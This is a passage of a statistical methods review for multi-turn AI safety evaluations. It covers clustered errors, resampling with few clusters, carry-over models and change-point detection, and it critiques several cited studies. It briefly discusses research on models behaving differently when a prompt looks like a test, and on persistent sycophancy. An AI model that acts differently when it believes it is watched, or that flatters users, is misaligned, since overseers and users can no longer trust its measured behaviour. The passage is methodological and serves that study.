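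Ignoring dependence can understate significance, although Schessl writes that it can only inflate it. This can happen when one series alternates, as when a simulated user pushes at every second turn. If the two series have autocorrelations of −0.3 and 0.5, 200 turns carry as much information about their correlation as 270 independent ones.

An association had to pass both corrections, so the severe formula may have removed some that resampling alone would have kept. But the formula can't explain every loss. Both associations between manipulation and compression-based measures failed, although these measures had an autocorrelation of only 0.11, for which the formula removes about a fifth of the observations. All three associations with rolling averages survived, despite an autocorrelation of 0.91. Some printed p-values also don't follow from the formula. For example, a correlation of 0.032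 with 1,317 effective observations gives a p-value of 0.25, but the paper reports 0.072.

The correction is still too lenient, because all 202 conversations came from five German-speaking users. One person's conversations probably share topics, habits and a writing style, but resampling by conversation treats them as unrelated. The hold-out conversations came from the same five people, so an association that recurred there may still be specific to them. Resampling by user would not solve this, because five users are too few. A test that reverses the signs of five users' results has only 32 possible patterns, so its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.0625.

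The two problems bias the 42% figure in opposite directions, so a sound correction could remove a larger or smaller share of the findings. The design effect justifies some correction whatever the true share is.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already brought the standard remedy to AI testing. Miller, who works at Anthropic, was concerned with questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, but the method is the same for turns in a conversation. Economists call each group a cluster. The tester subtracts the overall average from every score, multiplies each pair of differences within a cluster, and adds the products to the ordinary variance:

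SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × (sum of the products of all pairs within clusters)

Each pair counts twice, once in each order. If the scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The tester doesn't have to specify how dependence fades over turns, because the formula uses whatever pattern is in the data.

For the invented conversations A, B and C, the average of 6.5 has an ordinary standard error of 0.55 and a clustered one of 0.83. In Miller's real examples, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10 for one reading test, 3.05 for another, and 1.88 for MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. With a multiplier of 1.88, MGSM's 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.28.

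Miller recommends comparing two models on the same material by subtracting their scores question by question and clustering the differences. In a long safety test, two conversations from the same scenario soon diverge, so the tester can subtract the models' average scores for each scenario instead. Miller also advises publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

Turns are grouped within conversations, and conversations within scenarios, so the tester must choose which level to cluster by. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that clustering too finely produces false positives, and that the problem grows as more observations accumulate in the same clusters. Clustering too coarsely reduces statistical power, and can also produce false positives if it leaves few clusters. One rule of thumb they discuss is to use the level that gives the largest standard error. For an experiment,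 they advise against clustering more finely than the level at which researchers assigned the treatment. A tester who gives a safety instruction to some scenarios and not others should therefore cluster by scenario, even with thousands of conversations. Clustering by conversation is enough for a claim about the tested scenarios alone, if the tester assigned instructions to each conversation independently.

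Several later works build on Miller's. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for these calculations. Its paper says that all of its methods are decades old and that only a convenient tool was missing. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses* used a study from the medical journal *JAMA* to show that ignoring the correlation between repeated replies leads to misleading claims of statistical significance.

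### Resampling, random effects and differencing

Clustered standard errors suit averages and regression coefficients. For a statistic with no simple formula, such as the median turn of the first failure or the longest run of unsafe replies, the tester can use a block bootstrap. The computer draws 100 conversations with replacement from the original 100, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every turn of each chosen conversation in order, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing single turns instead would break up the conversations and give an interval that is too narrow.

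Some recent tests do this. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for multi-turn tests, resamples whole dialogues. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act safely, has 1,249 cases derived from 152 original trajectories, so it resamples the originals and keeps each one's variants together. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests defensive models against social engineering in live exchanges and resamples its 20 families of scenarios. It cautions that the resulting intervals describe variation among the scenarios its researchers wrote and do not guarantee anything about real use.

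Random effects, as in the multilevel growth curves, are better when researchers want to study the differences between conversations or scenarios. But a random intercept treats any two turns of a conversation as equally correlated, so it misses the extra similarity between adjacent turns. MacKinnon and colleagues note that even giving each cluster its own fixed level rarely removes all the dependence within it, which is why economists usually add clustered standard errors.

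Schessl also recommends differencing, which means analysing the change from the previous turn instead of the score itself. In Schessl's data, this cut the autocorrelation of one running total from 0.93 to 0.12. It works well there because the change in a running total is what the latest turn added. But if ordinary turn scores are independent, differencing doubles their variance and introduces an autocorrelation of −0.5. Differencing is right when the question is what sets off a change. In a conversation that breaks at turn 4 and stays unsafe, for example, the difference is zero at every turn except the fourth, so an analysis of differences could detect what triggered the break but not how long the unsafe behaviour lasted.

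### Too few clusters

Cluster methods use the clusters in the sample to estimate how much conversations or scenarios vary. With only a few clusters, this estimate is imprecise and too low, however many turns each one contains. It is too low because each cluster pulls the overall average towards itself, making its own distance from that average look smaller than it should. In the invented table, using only the three conversation averages of 8.5, 5.5 and 5.5 gives a standard error of 1.00, compared with 0.83 from Miller's formula. With three clusters, the multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 4.3, so the interval runs from 2.2 to beyond the top of the ten-point scale.

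Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly resampling fails with few clusters. SWE-bench Verified is a coding test with 500 tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a small number of projects, calculated a 95% interval by resampling whole projects, and checked how often it contained the score on all 500 tasks:

| Projects | Tasks from each | Intervals containing the full score |
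|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 | 40 | 0% |

With only one project, every cluster resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Ordinary intervals, which ignore the grouping, did much better there and contained the full score 83% of the time, because tasks from the same project were barely correlated (an ICC of about 0.03). Cluster resampling did better on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of each maths problem by changing its details and had an ICC of about 0.74. With 100 problems from ten templates, ordinary intervals contained the full score 51% of the time, while intervals from cluster resampling contained it 85% of the time, still short of 95%.

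When failures are rare, resampling items can also give unstable results. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 replies each. For harmful replies, the p-value was 0.025 by the standard method and 0.18 by resampling items. Almost all the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect, but a few had so little variation in harmful behaviour that their standard errors became unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result. Twenty items are too few to show which p-value is more accurate, so the finding should be tested on more items before anyone relies on it.

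Other methods work better when there are few clusters. The jackknife leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate moves. In the invented table, it gives the correct standard error of 1.00 and shows that removing conversation A would lower the average from 6.5 to 5.5. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports simulations in which jackknife-based methods also work well when one cluster is much larger than the rest, as in logs where a single conversation runs to hundreds of turns. For regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely adding the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in the sample but randomly reverses either all of a cluster's errors or none of them.

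Neither method can supply information about scenarios that nobody tested. Qiu estimates the ICC from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten problems each and an ICC of 0.74, this makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. The widened intervals contained the full score 93% to 98% of the time on the GSM-Symbolic designs that drew several problems from each template. When Qiu instead scored whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage fell to 76% with ten templates. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply is the same kind of statistic, so a safety team that reports it should first check the widened interval on existing data. The ICC also varies between models, so a value estimated on one model may not suit another. A team still planning its test can avoid most of these problems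 by spreading the same number of conversations over more scenarios.

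## Dynamic structural equation models

Dynamic structural equation models (DSEM) estimate how much of a lapse in safety behaviour carries over to the next turn and how much this carryover differs between conversations. Clustered standard errors correct for the resemblance between neighbouring turns but don't measure it. A safety team may want to measure it because a chatbot that recovers one reply after a lapse poses a different problem from one that takes ten, even if both behave equally safely on average. Asparouhov, Hamaker and Muthén described the general framework in 2018, and it is available in the statistics program Mplus. *A Primer on Two-Level Dynamic Structural Equation Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* introduces it for psychologists, starting from a single person's measurements. *At the Frontiers of Modeling Intensive Longitudinal Data* applies it to the COGITO study, in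 which 204 people rated their moods on about 100 days each.

### The equations

The first step is to split each turn score into the conversation's usual level and a deviation from it:

y_ti = μ_i + d_ti

The deviation depends on the previous turn's deviation, a predictor and noise:

d_ti = φ_i·d_(t−1)i + β·x_ti + e_ti

The predictor x_ti could be how hard the user pushes at turn t, compared with that user's average. The noise e_ti has variance σ²_i. Each conversation i has its own μ_i, φ_i and σ²_i, which the software treats as random effects.

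μ_i is the conversation's usual safety level, φ_i is the carry-over, which determines how long a lapse lasts, and σ²_i describes how erratic the model is. Suppose a reply scores one point below the usual level and nothing else disturbs the conversation. Three turns later, φ³ of the lapse remains, which is 0.03 points if φ is 0.3 and 0.51 points if φ is 0.8. The total loss over that reply and all later ones is 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.4 points if φ is 0.3 and 5 points if φ is 0.8.

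Carry-over also increases the overall spread of scores. With no predictor, their standard deviation is σ/√(1 − φ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is one point, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.05 points when φ is 0.3 and 1.67 points when φ is 0.8. A tester who compared only the scores' standard deviations would call the chatbot with a φ of 0.8 more erratic, although its noise is no larger.

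*Everyday State Attachment* (Tammilehto, Kaurin and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier research on people's sense of security in relationships for this mistake. The study used DSEM to separate noise from carry-over in 249 adults in two groups, who answered phone questionnaires seven or ten times a day for a week. People who usually felt secure had smaller disturbances. Similar results in earlier diary studies may be partly due to scores near the top of the scale having little room to vary, which could also make a chatbot that usually scores 9.5 out of 10 look steady.

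Differences in carry-over can predict outcomes that averages do not. Among the younger adults in COGITO, those with more depressive symptoms at the start had more carry-over of negative mood, which predicted more symptoms at the end. Average mood did not predict later symptoms. But this was one of nine indirect routes the researchers examined. Only two had intervals that excluded zero, and neither appeared in the older adults.

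Conversations in a safety test are also grouped by scenario. *Three-Level Dynamic Structural Equation Modeling* (Asparouhov and Muthén, 2025) extends the framework to people grouped within larger clusters, and a tester could use the same structure for conversations within scenarios.

### When user and model react to each other

If the judge also scores the user's messages, the analyst can write one equation for each side. Let p be the user's pressure and d the safety of the model's reply, both measured as deviations from the conversation's usual level:

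p_t = φ_p·p_(t−1) + γ·d_(t−1) + noise

d_t = φ·d_(t−1) + β·p_t + noise

The terms with γ and β are called cross-lagged paths. In COGITO, both paths ran from one day to the next, and any influence between moods within a day appeared as a correlation between the two noise terms. The order is clearer in a conversation because the user's message comes first in every turn. The assistant can respond to that message within the same turn, but the user can respond to the assistant only in the next turn.

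Leaving out the user can make the model's carry-over look larger than it is. Suppose the model's carry-over φ is 0.3, the user has no carry-over, each extra point of pressure lowers safety by 0.5 points, and a one-point lapse raises the user's pressure by 0.4 points. After a one-point lapse, the next reply is 0.3 points lower because of the model's own carry-over and another 0.2 points lower because of the extra pressure. The lapse therefore halves each turn, leaving 0.125 points after three turns, compared with 0.027 from the model's carry-over alone. An analyst without the user's equation would estimate a carry-over of 0.5 and attribute all of it to the model.

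*Antecedents and Consequences of Child Externalizing Problems* fits DSEM to similar exchanges between parents and children during play and clean-up, using each side's recent behaviour, such as the child's disobedience and the parent's praise or negative talk.

Cross-lagged paths don't prove causation. If a conversation moves to a more dangerous subject, the user may push harder and the replies may become less safe, even if neither affects the other. Separating out each conversation's usual level removes the influence of anything that stays constant throughout it, but not of things that change, such as its subject. *At the Frontiers* suggests assigning an intervention to randomly chosen moments, which a tester can easily do with a simulated user.

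Another experimental approach is to change the conversation partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, both against copies of themselves and against other models. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners' style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping compared where the debates ended rather than regressing each reply on the previous one, so their measure shows which model moved further but not how much carries over from one turn to the next.

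### Trends and permanent shifts

The basic model assumes that each conversation is stationary, meaning that φ lies between −1 and 1 and the usual level does not change. A steady decline, like conversation B's, breaks this assumption and looks like carry-over. If scores fall by 0.05 points per turn over 50 turns, with independent noise of one point, a model without a trend would estimate φ at about 0.3 when the true value is zero.

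The analyst can add a slope for each conversation, as in a growth curve, and estimate carry-over around that trend line. *The interdependence of substance use, satisfaction with life, and psychological distress* does this for 164 people measured 11 times, using the previous departure from the trend as the predictor instead of the previous score.

But some declines result from carry-over. A conversation that begins well above its usual level will fall towards it, quickly at first and then more slowly. GPT-OSS-20B's decline on the medical request in Salmani and Lewis's test fits this pattern. A usual level of 28% and a carry-over of 0.78 reproduce its shares of safe replies at turns 1, 6 and 51, but so does a line with a bend at turn 6. Removing the trend first would also remove the evidence of this kind of carry-over. *At the Frontiers* advises researchers to base the decision to remove a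 trend on whether they think it is separate from the process or part of it, and warns that the choice can change the results substantially.

Sudden, permanent drops, such as conversation C's fall from 8 to 3, cause a similar problem. The basic model has no term for a change in the usual level, so it treats the drop as one large disturbance that hardly fades, which pushes φ towards 1.

### Short conversations

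A simple way to remove the usual level is to subtract each conversation's observed average, but this biases the estimate of φ downwards. With two turns, the deviations from the average are always equal and opposite, so the estimate is −1 whatever the true carry-over. With T turns, the bias is roughly −(1 + φ)/T, so a true carry-over of 0.3 is estimated as about 0.17 with ten turns and 0.27 with 50. Generating more conversations of the same length doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

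DSEM reduces the problem by treating the usual level as unknown and estimating it together with φ. *Latent mean centering with brms* shows how to do this in brms, a free R package, and notes that subtracting observed averages also biases the effects of other predictors. In *A Tutorial on Bollen and Brand’s Approach to Modeling Dynamics*, Dishop and DeShon (2022) recommend a different model for studying carry-over, which they say performs better than the usual multilevel regression.

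Even an unbiased method gives an imprecise estimate of carry-over from one short conversation. If φ is 0.3, the standard error of its estimate from a single conversation is about 0.29 with 11 turns and 0.13 with 51. The substance-use study assumed the same carry-over for everyone, on the grounds that 11 measurements were too few to estimate a separate value for each person. A tester with ten-turn conversations would probably have to do the same.

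### Errors by the judge

Random errors by the judge also make carry-over look smaller. Suppose 70% of the variation in scores within a conversation comes from the replies and 30% from errors that are independent from turn to turn, which gives a reliability of 0.7. The errors add to the variation but don't carry over, so a true φ of 0.8 appears as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The tester would conclude that 18% of a lapse remains after three turns, when the correct figure is 51%.

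The correlation between scores two turns apart can reveal the problem. If the true carry-over were 0.56 and the judge made no errors, this correlation would be 0.56², or 0.31. Here it is 0.8² × 0.7, or 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by the correlation between adjacent turns, 0.56, recovers the true carry-over of 0.8. DSEM can use this pattern to model measurement error separately, but doing so takes more data. A second judge scoring the same replies independently provides more direct information about the errors.

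The correction assumes that errors at different turns are unrelated. A judge that reads the whole conversation may mark a reply down because the previous one was unsafe. This would create carry-over in the scores even if the replies had none.

### Safe/unsafe labels

Many judges only label replies as safe or unsafe. For these labels, DSEM assumes that each reply has a continuous underlying tendency to be unsafe, and that the label is "unsafe" whenever this tendency crosses a threshold. If the average tendency is 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold, 10% of replies are unsafe. If the previous turn raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, the risk increases to 32%.

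The analyst has to decide whether the label or the underlying tendency carries over from one turn to the next. If the label carries over, only an unsafe reply affects the next turn, whereas if the tendency does, a nearly unsafe reply can also raise the risk. McNeish, Somers and Savord (2024), in *Dynamic structural equation models with binary and ordinal outcomes in Mplus*, warn of complications with binary and ordinal outcomes, although most guides mention such models only briefly or treat them as a simple extension of the continuous case.

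Software has also been a limitation. Labella (March 2018), in *Lagged ordinal variables*, asked on the Mplus forum about five-level anger ratings of parents and children, with 30 to 40 ratings per person. Muthén confirmed that Mplus could not yet use an ordinal variable's previous value as a predictor. The later study of parents and children used a newer version that could do this with binary variables.

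Rare failures are a harder problem for these models than software is. If 1% of replies are unsafe, 100 conversations of 20 turns each will contain about 20 unsafe replies, and most conversations will have none. Such data can't show whether carry-over differs between conversations, and even the estimate of average carry-over will be very uncertain.

### Priors and convergence

Mplus fits these models with Bayesian methods because they have too many random effects for conventional estimation. It draws thousands of plausible values for every unknown quantity, and the distribution of those values gives the estimates and intervals. For COGITO, the researchers ran two chains of 50,000 draws, discarded the first half of each and kept every tenth draw from the rest.

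The analyst then checks that the chains have converged to the same distribution. A standard measure is the ratio of the total variation across the chains to the variation within each, which should be very close to one. The study of parents and children used a threshold of 1.05. Analysts also plot the draws to look for trends or jumps.

The COGITO researchers used the program's default priors, which contain very little information, so the data largely determined the results. A safety test with a dozen short conversations would depend much more on the priors, so the tester should refit the model with different priors. If a conversation scores 10 at every turn, it provides no evidence about its own carry-over, and its carry-over estimate comes almost entirely from the other conversations.

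It is hard to tell whether carry-over differs between conversations, because the estimated variance of φ is always positive. Its interval therefore never includes zero, even if every conversation has the same φ. *At the Frontiers* also found the deviance information criterion, the standard Bayesian measure for comparing models, too unstable to rely on. A tester can instead simulate conversations that all have the same φ, fit the model to them, and see how much variation in φ the software estimates.

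### A restoring force in eight turns

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used a simpler model to study whether language models keep moving further from their instructions. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points totalling 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asked for increasingly conflicting changes, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another task, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations.

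Dongre and colleagues measured drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Here the distributions were the tested model's predictions for the next piece of text and those of GPT-4.1. Drift fluctuated but did not keep growing. To explain this, they regressed the change in drift on its current level:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

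They interpreted a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards an equilibrium. Adding D_t to both sides gives D_(t+1) = a + (1 + b)·D_t + noise, which is a lag-1 model with φ = 1 + b. It has the same usual level and carry-over for every conversation. The published slopes imply these values:

| Model | Reminders of the goal | Slope b | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 |
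| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 |

A negative slope is weak evidence of a restoring force because pure noise produces one too. If each turn's drift is independent of the last, φ is zero and b is −1. Similarly, a six on a die is usually followed by a lower number, although nothing pulls the die back. For independent, normally distributed noise, the regression would explain half the variation in the changes, and the correlation between the level and the next change would be −0.71. Dongre and colleagues report that their regressions explained 28% to 72% of the variation. They describe rank correlations below −0.7 as support for restoring dynamics, but two of the six correlations in their table are weaker than that.

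The series also seem to have been very short. All six rank correlations are possible with seven pairs of numbers, which suggests that each regression used the seven transitions in a single eight-turn series, perhaps an average over conversations. With seven transitions, the short-series bias lowers the expected slope for pure noise to about −1.14, with a standard error of roughly 0.4. Five of the six slopes are well within that range. The sixth implies a φ of −1.44, which would make deviations switch direction and grow by 44% every turn.

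In a short series, drift without an equilibrium can even look as if it has one. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus noise, so nothing pulls it back and the true slope is zero. Yet the estimated slope is negative in about 95% of random walks with 25 transitions. If an analyst pools conversations with different usual levels, the bias goes the other way, towards zero. Readers can therefore infer very little from the sign of b without knowing the length of the series and the differences between conversations.

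Drift stayed within limits over the turns tested. In the simulated customer conversations, reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a lower equilibrium. In a lag-1 model, however, a single reminder is a disturbance whose effect fades, and only a continuing intervention changes the equilibrium. Their graph shows drift resuming after the reminders in some cases. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although they describe a consistent fall. A model can also settle at an equilibrium that is stable but unsafe.

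### Persistence without carry-over

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked whether a behaviour becomes more likely once it has appeared in a conversation. They studied false answers, refusals of harmful requests, and sycophancy, using two datasets for each. They had three open-weight models answer the questions in 100 conversations of 20 turns for each dataset, and labelled most replies by looking for matching answers or phrases.

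They treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability that a behaviour appears depends only on whether it appeared in the previous turn. They measured persistence with the trace, which is the probability that a behaviour present in one turn is also present in the next, plus the probability that a behaviour absent in one turn is also absent in the next. The trace is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 across the datasets and reached almost 1.6 for refusals.

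The trace of the transition matrix minus 1 is the lag-1 autocorrelation of the labels. It equals the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it minus the probability after a turn that did not. Simhi and colleagues pooled the transitions from all conversations without estimating a usual level for each conversation, so lasting differences between conversations can look like carry-over from one turn to the next.

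Suppose half the conversations have a constant failure rate of 10% and the other half 50%, and no reply affects the next. Then 30% of all replies fail, and both replies fail in (0.1² + 0.5²)/2, or 13%, of consecutive pairs. The probability of a failure is therefore 13/30, or 43%, after a failure and 24% after a reply that doesn't fail. It is higher after a failure only because a failure makes it more likely that the conversation is one of the riskier ones. The trace is 1.19, higher than the paper's averages of 1.12 and 1.13 for false answers.

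Without carry-over, the excess over 1 is the intraclass correlation (ICC), here 0.19. If the carry-over φ is the same in every conversation, the pooled autocorrelation is ICC + (1 − ICC) × φ, so many combinations of ICC and φ can produce the same pooled autocorrelation.

The conversations in this study are likely to differ from one another. The researchers arranged questions by similarity and took consecutive ones to make each conversation coherent. One conversation might therefore consist mostly of requests that a model always refuses, and another mostly of requests it always answers.

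Simhi and colleagues also found that behaviour two and three turns earlier helped predict the next reply, though much less than the most recent turn did. They interpret this as longer memory. The invented mixture produces the same pattern because each earlier failure is further evidence that the conversation belongs to the riskier half. A failure one turn back raises the probability of another by 19 percentage points. If the latest reply was a failure, a failure two turns back adds 9 points, and if the last two were both failures, a failure three turns back adds 2.

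The paper partly guards against this problem. In one check, the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. In another, with Llama-3.1-8B only, they compared replies to the same questions after turns with and without the behaviour. The traces were:

| Behaviour | Dataset | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same questions, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
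| False answers | TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal | SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal | Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy | User is right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy | User is wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling reduced the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. But shuffling also gives every conversation a similar mix of easy and difficult questions, which removes the differences between conversations that can imitate carry-over, so the check can't separate the two explanations.

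Comparing the same questions is more informative because it keeps the topics coherent. The differences are then 3 to 20 percentage points, averaging about 10, compared with 31 in the main analysis. Much of the original persistence therefore seems to have come from the questions, although the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the main analysis averages three models. Some of the remaining effect may not be carry-over from the last reply either, because conversations that differ in that reply may also differ in earlier ones.

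There is also good evidence that conversation history has some effect. Of the questions that appeared in several conversations with similar questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave both kinds of reply to between 9% and 33%, depending on the dataset. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removes nearly all the randomness from their replies, so the history must have caused almost all of these differences. This doesn't show that a behaviour makes itself more likely.

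Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between a model's average internal activity when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). They describe this as a "geometric trap" that holds the model in its current behaviour. But when they shuffled the questions, the traces fell sharply while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle may therefore mean only that the model represents refusing and answering very differently.

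A DSEM with a usual level for each conversation would remove lasting differences between conversations, like those in the 10% and 50% example. But question difficulty can also change gradually within a conversation as one topic leads to the next, so the analyst would also need to include each question's usual failure rate as a predictor. This is possible when the same question appears in many conversations. Replaying a conversation with only the previous reply changed would test carry-over directly.

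## Finding the turn at which behaviour changes

Change-point methods divide a trajectory into stretches with different behaviour and estimate the turn at which each new stretch begins. They can model a chatbot that behaves one way until turn 12 and another way from then on. A growth curve describes steady change and a carry-over model describes lapses that fade, so neither has a term for such a shift.

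Once a conversation has ended, an analyst can look for the turn at which behaviour changed by comparing the scores before and after it. This suits a tester who wants to read what the user wrote just before the change. A company that wants to interrupt a conversation has to detect the change while the conversation is still going on, which is harder because the first few low scores after a change look the same as low scores that occur by chance.

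### Looking back over a finished conversation

Penalised segmentation gives each stretch its own average and adds up the squared distances of the scores from those averages. Extra stretches always reduce this total, so the analyst adds a penalty for each change and chooses the division with the lowest sum. A common penalty is twice the noise variance times the natural logarithm of the number of turns. With a variance of one and six turns, that is 3.6. The invented conversations A (nearly flat), B (a steady slide from 8 to 3) and C (a single drop from 8 to 3) then give these sums:

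| Conversation | No change | Best single change | Best two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **1.5** | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| B | 17.5 | **7.6** | 8.7 |
| C | 37.5 | **3.6** | 7.2 |

Choosing the lowest sum gives the right result for A, which has no change, and for C, which drops at turn 4. But it also puts a change at turn 4 of B, which lost one point at every turn. If each stretch can have its own slope, a single line fits B exactly, so the false break is no longer reported. An analyst should therefore try a straight line before reporting a break.

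There are 2^49, or about 560 trillion, ways to divide a 50-turn conversation into stretches. The computer avoids checking them all by working forwards from the first turn. The best division of the first t turns consists of a last stretch and the best division of the turns before it, which the computer has already found. So at turn t it tries at most t starting points for the last stretch, or at most 1,275 over all 50 turns.

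PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, also discards a starting point once its score is worse than that of the best division, even before adding the penalty for a new change. Later scores can't make that starting point the best choice, so PELT gives the same answer as the full search. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the record if changes keep occurring. This speed matters for logs with hundreds of thousands of turns, but hardly for one conversation.

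Even with the usual penalty, roughly one in ten flat 50-turn conversations with independent noise will show a false change. Carry-over makes false changes more common, because a lapse that takes several turns to fade looks like a new level.

A Bayesian change-point model gives every turn a probability of being the one where behaviour changed, whereas segmentation picks out one turn without showing how certain that choice is. In an invented example, the scores for ten turns are 8, 9, 7, 8, 8, 6, 7, 6, 6 and 5, and the level is assumed to be 8 before the change and 6 after it, with noise of one point. For each turn, the software calculates how probable the ten scores would be if the change had happened there, then multiplies that by the turn's prior probability. It then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

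If turns 2 to 10 have equal prior probabilities of being the turn at which behaviour changes, the posterior probability is 68% for turn 6 and 9% each for turns 5, 7 and 8, with the other turns sharing 4%. A tester who reads turns 5 to 8 therefore has a 96% chance of reading the turn at which behaviour changed. In practice, the levels before and after the change are also unknown, which spreads the probabilities more widely. The analyst should also give some prior probability to there being no change, or the analysis will place one in every conversation.

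### Sudden gains in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers have long used a simpler rule. In 1999 Tang and DeRubeis noticed that some depressed patients made much of their progress between two consecutive sessions. They defined a "sudden gain" as a fall in depression score that met three criteria. The score had to fall by at least 7 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, and by at least 25% of its previous value. The average score over the three sessions before the fall also had to be significantly higher than the average over the three after, with a t-statistic above 2.78.

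A tester could look for sudden losses of safety in the same way, but noise can trigger the rule. If scores are independent and the underlying level of safety never changes, each gap between turns has a 2.5% chance of meeting the third criterion. A 50-turn conversation has 45 gaps with at least three turns on each side, so that criterion alone would produce an average of 1.1 false losses per conversation. The other two criteria remove some of them, but how many depends on how large the noise is compared with the required fall.

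Gradual change causes false positives too, as Thomas and Persons argued in 2013 in *Sudden gains can occur in psychotherapy even when the pattern of change is gradual*. In conversation B, the first three scores average 7 and the last three average 4, which gives a t-statistic of 3.67 although nothing sudden happened. Only the 25% criterion excludes B, because the fall from 6 to 5 is 17%, and half a point of noise would be enough to change that. This criterion also becomes easier to meet as the score falls, since it requires a loss of 2.5 points from a score of 10 but only one point from a score of 4.

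### A change point for every conversation

Both segmentation and the sudden-gains rule treat each conversation on its own, and ten or twenty noisy turns often can't settle where a change happened. A multilevel change-point model analyses all the conversations together:

y_ti = μ_i − δ_i·[t ≥ τ_i] + e_ti

The bracket is 1 from turn τ_i onwards and 0 before it. Each conversation has its own starting level μ_i, drop δ_i and change point τ_i, all random effects. The software estimates the typical change point and how much change points vary between conversations, and uses both to improve the estimate for each conversation.

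If the ten scores above come from a scenario in which other conversations usually change around turn 8, with a standard deviation of one turn, the probability of a change at turn 6 falls from 68% to 37%. The probability is also 37% for turn 8, and 22% for turn 7. Turn 6 is still the most likely based on this conversation's scores alone, but ten scores are too few to outweigh the evidence from the other conversations.

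Researchers who study cognitive ageing have used such models to estimate when memory starts to decline faster before a dementia diagnosis. They have the same problem as safety testers, since each person takes only a limited number of memory tests. Their models usually let the slope, rather than the level, change at τ_i, which gives two connected lines.

Predictors can also shift the change point. *Education delays accelerated decline on a memory test in persons who develop dementia* (Hall et al., 2007) studied 117 people in the Bronx Aging Study. Each additional year of education delayed the start of faster decline by 0.21 years, but the decline was then steeper. A tester could similarly estimate whether a safety instruction delays the change or makes it smaller. An average over all turns could not distinguish these effects.

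Hall and colleagues included only people who had developed dementia, so it was reasonable to give everyone a change point. In a safety test, behaviour may never change in some conversations, so the model needs to estimate the share of conversations that have a change point. Otherwise it will assign one to conversations in which behaviour only fluctuates.

The usual assumption that change points follow a bell-shaped distribution may be wrong. If every conversation has the same 5% risk of breaking at each turn, more conversations break at turn 1 than at any other turn, and the number falls steadily from there. A break at turn 1 can't be detected from within the conversation, because there is no earlier score to compare it with.

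### Raising an alarm during a conversation

The standard alarm is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running total of how far scores have fallen below normal:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + μ0 − k − y_t)

Here μ0 is the normal level and k is an allowance, usually half the smallest fall worth detecting. The total starts at zero, never goes below it, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. With a normal level of 8, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the ten scores give:

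| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
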